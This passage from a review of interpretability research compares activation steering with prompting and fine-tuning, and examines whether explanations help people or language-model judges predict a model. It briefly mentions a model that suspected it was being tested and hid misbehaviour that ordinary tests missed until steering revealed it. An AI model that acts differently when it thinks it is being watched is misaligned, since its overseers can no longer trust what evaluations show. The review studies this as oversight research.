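On Qwen, training the located band clearly worked better than ordinary fine-tuning. It needed 3.3 million trained parameters instead of 15 million, and it passed again in two further training runs. Training all of Qwen's layers also taught the model to repeat questions that the user had already answered. Ordinary fine-tuning worked better on the other four models. This conclusion is least certain for Phi-4, because the model asked few needless questions to begin with, and training the band removed at least 61% of its total failures in every run.

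Further runs on Gemma suggest why a narrow band can fail. With three layers, training couldn't fit the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers, the model fitted them by never asking. It needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn to act on clear requests and still ask about ambiguous ones. Training fewer layers could change whether the model asked, but making that depend on the ambiguity of the request apparently required many more.

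Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which models would benefit from the narrower training. Their first rule, based on whether the direction for asking overlaps with a direction for the style of the reply, fitted Qwen and gemma but predicted the opposite of what happened on OLMo-3. A revised rule, based on the depth of the decision, failed on Phi-4, and the researchers stopped there rather than fit a third rule to five models. The models were small, the environment was artificial, and eight other model families didn't meet the study's entry conditions. Still, confirming a location through interventions in all five models was not enough to tell which kind of training would work.

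*Specialist Mediators* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for this. It proves that how well patching works at a location is distinct from how well the trainable parameters there can reproduce the patch. A patch can supply exactly the right activations for each input, while a trained band has to generate them itself. Training also changes which components matter. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) reports better results from choosing parameters by their forecast importance after fine-tuning than by their current importance.

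### Knowing a location and knowing a mechanism

Locating a mechanism shows where an intervention has an effect. Predicting what a permanent change will do also requires knowing how large the model's margin is, which other components push the output in the same direction, how they respond to the change, and when the behaviour should occur. Most of the failures above come from not knowing one of these. Phi-4's signs had a large margin and many contributing components. In Gemma, training the band changed the behaviour, but the behaviour was no longer limited to the intended condition.

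Finding a mechanism can make an intervention much more precise. Zavattari and colleagues studied why agents ask needless questions. In four of the five models, the activations correctly represented a clear request as clear even when the model went on to ask a question. Changing this representation in Qwen and gemma made almost no difference to whether they asked. The obvious fix, training these models to recognise ambiguity better, would have improved a part that already worked. In Phi-4, needless questions were associated with uncertainty about the request, so that training might help there.

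The researchers used this finding to steer Qwen only when its activations represented the request as clear but it was about to ask a question. Over 200 new episodes, total failures fell from 86–95 to 16–24, depending on the run, and the model asked only two to four fewer justified questions. The sign direction had no such condition, so it also damaged correct answers.

Sometimes the cause of a behaviour is outside the network. In the first problem studied, agents asked a question, received the answer and then asked again in 45 to 67% of episodes. The prompt left out the agent's own earlier question, so the agent had no record of having asked it. When the prompt included that question, the repetition disappeared in both of the models that were rechecked.

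If nobody knows the mechanism, a small trial of an intervention is more informative than knowing where to intervene. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast whether steering would cleanly shift a model towards or away from an answer, without harming related knowledge or general abilities. In one test on 500 questions with Qwen3-1.7B, forecasts from basic information about the question and method had an AUC of 0.67. Adding measurements of how clearly the steering direction separated right from wrong answers did not change the AUC, but adding the model's response to weak steering raised it to 0.78. Jing and colleagues measured preferences between two given answers and did not find that steering reliably corrected the text the model wrote. In the full set of 3,000 questions, the best direction produced a clean effect in only 12.3% of cases, compared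 with 8.9% for a random direction, so for most questions the right decision would have been not to steer.

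## How reliably internal steering works beside prompting and fine-tuning

Instead of steering a model internally, an engineer can write a better prompt or fine-tune the model. Since 2025, several benchmarks have compared all three methods.

### Where a steering direction comes from

Steering methods differ mainly in how they find the direction that they add to a model's activations. The simplest methods use contrasting examples. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, describe a popular recipe:

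1. Collect several hundred questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Decide at random which answer is A and which is B, so that the direction doesn't simply stand for a letter.
2. Run the model on each question with each answer appended, and record one layer's activations at the answer, h⁺ and h⁻.
3. Average the differences over the n questions: v = (1/n) × Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ).
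4. On a new prompt, replace the activations h with h + λv, where λ sets the strength. A negative λ suppresses the behaviour.

This method does not depend on how the model produces the behaviour. Researchers can even choose the layer by testing every layer on held-out questions, as Tan and colleagues did. The vector Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came from a simple version of this method.

A sparse autoencoder provides directions without contrasting examples. To steer towards a concept, one looks for a feature whose label matches it and sets that feature's coefficient z to a high value α. If d is the feature's direction, the activations become

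h + (α − z)d

This method again adds a multiple of one direction, but the direction is now chosen using an explanation, the feature's label. If the labels correctly describe what features do, they should be a good guide to steering.

### AxBench

In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared internal steering with prompting and fine-tuning in *AxBench*, using two layers each of the language models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They drew 500 concepts per layer from the automatically written labels of sparse-autoencoder features. For each concept, they had a larger language model write 72 responses that express it and added 72 ordinary responses from the model to be steered. For the prompting baseline, a language model turned each concept's description into an instruction.

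Each method then had to work the concept into answers to everyday requests. A language model judged every answer on how well it expressed the concept (C), how well it addressed the request (I) and how fluent it was (F), giving 0, 1 or 2 for each. The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. Methods with an adjustable strength got the best of 14 strengths for each concept, chosen on half of the requests and scored on the other half.

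The researchers also measured how well most of the methods could detect a concept in a text. The table gives averages over both models:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (trained edit to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
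| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting led only on the larger model, where it scored 1.07 and LoRA scored 0.59. On the smaller model, it tied with LoReFT at 0.71. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it could also be called steering because it learns a change to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged. The internal methods that did well, LoReFT and ReFT-r1, both learn from examples of the desired responses.

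The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature that best detected a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Evidently, a direction can accurately indicate that a concept is present and still do little to produce it.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels account for at least part of the autoencoders' low score. The automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas.

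### The rebuttal

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers an explanation for the mismatch between detection and steering. A feature can respond to a concept in the input without making related words more likely in the output, or the reverse. Keeping only features with a clear effect on the output improved steering scores two- to threefold.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with human ones. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball":

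1. For every feature and tag, measure how well the feature's activity on a post predicts the tag. The score combines precision (the share of posts flagged by the feature that have the tag) with recall (the share of tagged posts that the feature flags), and adjusts for how common the tag is.
2. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features with almost no effect on the output.
3. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag from each forum.
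4. Steer Gemma-2-9B with each feature at 20 strengths, choose the best strength, and score the answers as in AxBench.

On several forums, the features scored roughly 0.6, about the same as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and its scores rose too, possibly because a label like "baseball" is easier to understand than a typical automatic label.

Choosing better features and labels seems to explain most of the improvement. Wu and colleagues had already chosen a separate steering strength for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen present doing so for each feature as a departure from it. And 100 random features with their original labels scored clearly lower under the new steering procedure. The check on output effects made only a modest difference. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a filter based on both what activates a feature and what the feature does to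 the output was tested on 500 AxBench concepts. It beat the output check by 31% and the unfiltered features by 23%, so the output check must have done slightly worse than no filter.

The rebuttal is good evidence that explanations can guide control. When a feature's activity closely matches a recognisable topic, turning the feature up usually makes the model write about that topic. But Jørgensen and Hansen also made the task easier. AxBench gave each method a concept to produce, whereas the rebuttal kept only the concepts with the best-matching features. An engineer who needs one particular behaviour can't select concepts this way. The new topics may be easier for LoRA too, but the researchers didn't train LoRA on them. They also couldn't steer another model, Llama-3.1-8B, well with its autoencoders.

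In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, they turned up an alcohol feature and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then warned against excessive drinking, which scored 1.5 out of 2. With a China feature turned up, the model responded to a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by giving a guide to Beijing, which scored 0. They call feature steering an exercise in "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

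### Average effects and individual inputs

All these scores are averages, which can hide many failures. Suppose steering raises the logit of the desired answer, relative to the other answer, by 3 on 70 inputs and lowers it by 1 on the remaining 30. The average effect is +1.8, even though steering has the opposite of the intended effect on 30% of the inputs.

This example is realistic. Tan and colleagues made vectors for 40 sets of questions about behaviours and traits, using two chat models, and measured the effect on each question separately. For several of the behaviours, nearly half of the questions moved in the wrong direction. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. About a third of all questions moved the wrong way, with a range of 3 to 50% for individual behaviours. (A question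 that moves the wrong way makes the desired answer less likely but doesn't always change the model's choice.)

Some of the variation comes from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was A or B. Some vectors worked much better when it was A and others when it was B, even though the examples were balanced between the two.

Better examples may not make steering much more reliable either. Braun compared seven ways of writing them, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, but no version was clearly more reliable than the rest. Braun concludes that for many behaviours, no single direction represents the behaviour well.

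Steering also becomes less effective when prompts change. Tan and colleagues added text to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then applied a vector made without that text. Most vectors that worked without the added text still worked with it, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the text. This is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

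*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares steering with prompting at three levels of detail. Steering can match or beat prompting when a behaviour is described most broadly, but it falls further behind as the descriptions become more specific.

### Predicting where steering will work

Steering often fails, but one clue to where it will work is whether the differences between contrasting examples point in similar directions. If two pairs of examples give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) average to (1, 0), with a similarity of only 0.45. Braun found that steering vectors with higher average similarity to the differences had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way.

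Another clue is how far apart the two groups of activations are. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use the ratio

‖v‖² / (total variance of h⁺ + total variance of h⁻)

which is large when the groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each. Across six models and 38 datasets, its correlation with the strength of steering was 0.76, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation. To find out why, they generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the concept. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the averaged vector matched that direction. In real models, then, a low ratio probably means that the examples have not isolated the concept. The study covers only multiple-choice questions, and it doesn't establish that better separation causes better steering.

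In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) instead converts each layer's activations into scores for the next word, as in the study of sign errors, and measures how often the correct word scores highest. For 24 concepts in five models, accuracy at the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering. Part of this correlation arises because concepts with an accuracy near zero also have effects near zero. Without the low-accuracy concepts, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and at least 0.84 in the other three.

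Billa's results also help explain why probes steer badly. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe classified examples with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. He argues that the direction has to line up with the model's output step, so that adding it raises the score of the right word. His method picked an almost ideal layer for four of five tasks, but for the fifth, geography, its choice gave 0.1% of the best possible effect. All the tasks had one-word answers.

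These methods predict which concepts or layers are suitable for steering. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (*When is Your LLM Steerable?*, 2026) instead predict the outcome of a single attempt. They steered three small models (1.7 to 3 billion parameters) towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using difference-of-means vectors at 45 strengths and probe directions at 18. This gave 1.4 million answers. A language model labelled each answer as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful or over-steered (the answer is no longer coherent), and human raters largely agreed with its labels.

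Between 11 and 23% of the answers were successful, depending on the model and method. These rates include answers produced at steering strengths that were far too low or too high, so a well-chosen strength does better. But the right strength varied widely between concepts and somewhat between prompts. Steering a model to use simple formatting, such as emojis or capitals, was harder than steering it to ask a clarifying question or adopt a persona.

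The prediction works as follows:

1. Generate only the first six word pieces of the steered answer.
2. Run the unsteered model on the same text.
3. Compare the two sets of activations at several layers and positions, for example by how far they differ and whether the difference still points along the steering direction.
4. Give these measurements to a classifier built from decision trees, which predicts one of the three outcomes.

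Fan and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the three outcomes. For difference-of-means vectors, the classifier's F1 was about 0.80 on new prompts with familiar concepts and 0.72 on 30 unseen concepts. The classifier correctly labelled around 90% of over-steered answers. It was least accurate on successful answers, mislabelling 20 to 37% of them as under-steered.

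The classifier is accurate enough to save a lot of work. When the researchers tried at most the 20 strengths it ranked highest, they found a successful one about 98% as often as when they tried all 45, and they generated only 11% as much text. Someone still has to check the full answers, though, and no strength works for some combinations of prompt and concept.

### Side effects

A steering vector can have the intended effect on every input and still change other behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues measured these side effects for 67 behaviours in three models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They steered towards one behaviour at a time, increasing the strength only as far as the text stayed coherent, and had another model rate the text for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

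Steering one behaviour significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering in random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007. Many of the effects followed one pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse.

Researchers often check for side effects by measuring the similarity between two steering directions, but similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. It can't fully explain them because it is symmetric, and side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Low similarity to the refusal direction was no evidence that a vector wouldn't affect refusals.

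Ong and colleagues had more success by using unsteered text to estimate how a direction would change later layers, then applying probes to the estimate. For the side effects they flagged as large, this method correctly predicted an increase or a decrease 68 to 78% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide what to test, but not to replace testing.

Prompts also have side effects, so a fair comparison measures which method causes fewer for the same result. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models, measuring fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusals, social bias and truthfulness. No steering method made the model express the target concept more strongly than the better of two prompting methods did without causing more side effects overall. When the researchers applied steering to requests in Chinese, Korean,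 Italian and Spanish, the concept often still appeared, but fluency and relevance suffered more than in English.

One tested method, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), trains a small module to reproduce the changes that a prompt makes to a model's activations. It made the model express concepts very strongly, but it also had side effects.

How reliable steering needs to be depends on its purpose. A vector that worked on only some inputs could still have revealed misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 that the ordinary tests missed. But a good average effect is not enough to control a deployed model, because the vector may still shift behaviour the wrong way on some inputs and may change other behaviour too.

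### What each method needs

The methods also differ in the information and access they require:

| Method | What the user supplies | Access to the model | Explanation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A description of the behaviour | Text input | None |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of the desired responses | Weights, for training | None |
| Difference of means | Examples with and without the behaviour | Activations, whenever the model runs | None |
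| Autoencoder feature | A trained autoencoder and a suitable feature | Activations, whenever the model runs | A correct account of what the feature does |

Users with only text access to a model can prompt it but can't alter its activations. Those with full access have some reasons to consider steering. It takes up no space in the prompt, and users can adjust its strength continuously or turn it off. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's parameters and can damage what it has learned. Tan and colleagues also cite evidence that steering can withstand attacks that defeat prompts and fine-tuning.

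The benchmarks support the pragmatists' advice to try a prompt first when one can describe the behaviour in words. But AxBench and the comparison by Yang and colleagues mostly test whether a method can add a given concept to an answer, and developers train chat models to follow that kind of instruction. Removing Sonnet's suspicion that it was in a test is a different kind of task, and an instruction to stop suspecting a test might well have made the model more suspicious. The AxBench ranking is therefore weak evidence of which method would work best there.

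## Whether the explanations help people predict a model

A steering vector can work even if nobody understands it, but an explanation should leave a person better informed. One way to check is to ask the person what the model will do. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. They use two tasks from earlier work by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim:

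- **Forward simulation.** The person sees an input and an explanation, and predicts the output.
- **Counterfactual simulation.** The person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and predicts what the model will return after a change to the input.

One counterfactual question about the toy function is what it outputs when c is set to 0. Someone who has only the attribution scores could easily answer 4.5, while someone who knows the formula will correctly answer 0.

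In forward simulation, the explanation can reveal the output that people are asked to predict, as when it says why a review is positive. Some researchers therefore show explanations only during the participants' training. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes experiments in which people studied five images with explanations and then predicted a classifier's output on seven new images without explanations.

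The right answer in these tests is the model's output, even when that output is wrong. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tested people on pictures of birds, points out that a participant can identify the bird correctly and still fail to predict the model's mistake.

Researchers measure the feeling of understanding separately from understanding itself, because psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand the workings of everyday things. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) raises the concern that explanations could likewise make users feel better about an AI system without giving them any insight into it.

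### Early results for attributions

Attributions sometimes helped people predict a model. Hase and Bansal found that LIME improved both kinds of simulation for a classifier of tabular data. But in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit a text and see how the prediction and any explanation changed. They then did only slightly better than random guessing, with or without explanations, even for linear models that add up a weight for each word. Attribution scores describe such models very well, so participants probably did poorly because people can't learn the weights of so many words.

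A bad explanation can make people worse at predicting a model. In *Sparks of Explainability*, one control group saw maps of whatever stands out visually in a picture, regardless of what the classifier used, and predicted the classifier less accurately than people who had no explanation.

### Three experiments on causal understanding

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, studied an agent that had learned to play a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. They drew a causal graph of the game by hand, with an action attached to each arrow, and estimated the strength of the links from the agent's recorded play. A program answered questions about the agent by following the arrows. For example, its answer to why the agent hadn't built barracks was that supply depots were more desirable because the goal was to destroy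 more units and buildings.

The experiment had 120 participants in four equal groups. They watched five clips of the game, with or without explanations, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight more. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1. The average scores were:

| Explanation | Score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| Causal graph with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
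| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

With the simpler causal graph, people predicted about five and a half of the eight actions correctly, compared with a little over four without explanations. They also found these explanations more complete and satisfying than the lists of variables. But they did not rate their own understanding significantly higher, and the effect on their trust in the agent was not significant either.

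Warren and colleagues found something closer to the opposite. They asked 127 people to predict the verdicts of a simulated app that estimates whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit. The app applied a standard formula to five features, such as weight and units of alcohol. Participants judged 40 cases with feedback and then 40 without. The feedback took one of three forms:

- Counterfactual: with 3 units instead of 4, John "would have been under the limit."
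- Causal: "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units."
- Description only: "John is over the limit."

| Feedback | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People clearly liked and trusted the counterfactual explanations more than the causal ones, but the difference in accuracy between the groups who received them could be due to chance. Only the counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the people who got bare descriptions. With practice, people in all groups improved on cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, which have just two values, but not on those that depended on weight, units or drinking time.

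Warren and colleagues' causal sentence names one feature without describing how it affects the result. It is closer to an attribution that reports only the top-scoring feature than to a causal model. The counterfactual sentence names the same feature and adds a value for it that would have changed the result, so people's preference for it is unsurprising.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses "causal understanding" to mean the ability to predict the effect of an intervention. A feature visualization is an artificial image optimised to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. Supporters of the method think these images isolate what causes the unit to respond, whereas photographs also contain things that merely occur together, such as a dog's eyes and its face.

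Participants saw nine reference images for a unit in an image classifier. They then chose which of two copies of a new photograph, each with a square patch covering a different part, would activate the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. Participants were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations, 66 to 67% with photographs or other reference images, and 60% with no reference images. The two lead authors scored slightly higher with photographs (73%) than with visualizations (69%). The visualizations therefore gave people some information about what causes a unit to activate, but no more than ordinary photographs did.

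These results can't settle whether attributions or causal models of a network help people more. The StarCraft graph describes the game and the effects of the agent's actions, not how the agent's network chooses an action. Zimmermann and colleagues looked inside a network, but they tested knowledge of single units, not of how units together produce an output. The StarCraft study is still encouraging for causal explanations in general, because people who could follow a chain of effects predicted better than people who saw a list of relevant variables.

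### Attributions against a model's own rationales

Many recent studies replace the human participants with language models, which can make thousands of predictions cheaply. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used a language model in this way to compare attributions with rationales, the explanations that a model writes for its own answers. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A method related to SHAP found the sentence or word in the passage that most affected each answer, and a template turned the result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The rationales were either reasoning written before the answer or a justification written after it.

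Another language model, GPT-5-mini, acted as the judge. It saw a question, the model's answer and a second question about the same passage, and predicted the model's answer to the second question. The table shows how many percentage points its accuracy rose, over 1,204 pairs of questions, when it also saw an explanation of the first answer:

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
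| Reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most important word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

For Llama, a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by only 4.5 points, so the attribution method had found something useful. But according to the instructions in the paper's appendix, the judge never saw the passage. A quoted sentence could therefore have helped simply by letting the judge look up the answer to the second question. This would explain why single words were useless and why three sentences helped more than one.

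The same problem affects the reasoning. When Hong and Roth gave the judge Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the other models' answers, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points on average. They conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task and less from information about the particular model. A fairer comparison would give the judge the passage in both conditions and add the explanation in only one. Until someone runs that comparison, the table is weak evidence that an observer can learn much about how the model works from either kind of explanation.

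### Self-explanations, people and language-model judges

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), tested people as well as language models. In it, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. They saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a variant, first without GPT-4's explanation of the original answer and then with it. For example, a question about whether a cheetah could outrun a car might become one about a sports car.

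With the explanations, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. The paper concludes that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both people and language models, but this conclusion seems too strong for people.

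The language-model judges gained much more, about 15 percentage points for the stronger of two judges and 30 for the weaker. But on the questions the volunteers answered, a judge's predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. A large gain for a language model is therefore poor evidence that people would benefit too.

The most favourable results for self-explanations come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients whose records differ in at most two features. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

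(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 4 of a possible 20 points, or 20%. The results ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues also tried explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer. These helped less, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the particular model, because another model's explanation should contain much the same information about the task.

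Between 5 and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer was to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, its answer was to swerve.

Self-explanations may be less useful outside such structured cases. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using five language models as observers. Explanations from two ordinary Qwen models did not improve the observers' predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

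### Judges that don't need the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a language-model judge can score well without relying on the explanation. The judges predicted how a small classifier had labelled texts, for instance which profession it had assigned to the subject of a short biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a judge that always gave the true label would score 50%.

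On several datasets, judges that knew only the task and the names of the classes scored over 70%, without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's predictions. A score that high requires also reproducing at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, which the judges presumably did because the same texts misled both. Adding attributions, rationales or descriptions of the classifier's internal concepts usually changed the score very little. On one set of biographies, a method that described the concept for "dentist" with words like "Ph.D." and "Professor" scored exactly the same as one that used "teeth" and "Dentistry".

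Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_0" keeps the judge from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues built a deliberately empty explanation that contained only the name of the predicted class, and it scored higher than every real concept-based method they tested.

They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that judges ignore explanations. An explanation might add nothing to the information a judge already had, and explanations did help more on a harder task with easily confused emotions. Still, the finding changes how we should read the other studies, because a judge's accuracy with an explanation is evidence for that explanation only if we also know the judge's accuracy without it. Hong and Roth and Mayne and colleagues do report the difference, so this problem doesn't invalidate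 their results. But the difference can understate an explanation's value if the judge could already solve the task, and overstate it if the explanation supplies missing facts, as the quoted sentences probably did. Mayne and colleagues' comparison with other models' explanations is the best protection against the second error.

The older experiments used people rather than language-model judges, but people can also rely on what they already know. In Zimmermann and colleagues' test, participants were right 60% of the time without any reference images. Experiments with people therefore also need a group without explanations, and all three of the causal experiments had one.

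### People and circuits

No published study appears to have tested whether people can predict or control a network better when they have a circuit or a causal model of its computation. Huang and colleagues used causal variables to predict when Llama would answer wrongly, but a program made those predictions.

The closest experiment is in *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which let people without a background in AI perform activation patching in a web browser. For example, a user could drag an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower onto one about the Colosseum and watch the model's answer change from "Rome" to "Paris". Of 61 participants, 32 used this tool and 29 used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a language model. All then took a 13-question test on how such models produce text.

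PatchLens users averaged 7.4 correct answers and the others 8.7, a difference that could be chance. The PatchLens users nevertheless rated their understanding slightly higher (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5). The tool encouraged people to experiment, since 21 of its 32 users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 others. But the test covered general knowledge about language models, and no one had to predict what a particular model would do.

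Other recent studies address this question less directly. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) studied how AI experts interpret descriptions of a network's internal features, not whether they could predict the model. In *DimSteer* (2026), 16 people revised texts by prompting a model or by moving sliders that steered its style. This tests how well people can control a model, but the sliders come with no explanation of the mechanism behind them.

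A study of circuits would have to include many prompts that the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared several circuits for the name task with the full GPT-2 small. The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but on only 11.4 to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Someone who followed such a circuit could predict the model's correct answers very well, but anyone who knows which name should come next could do that without the circuit.
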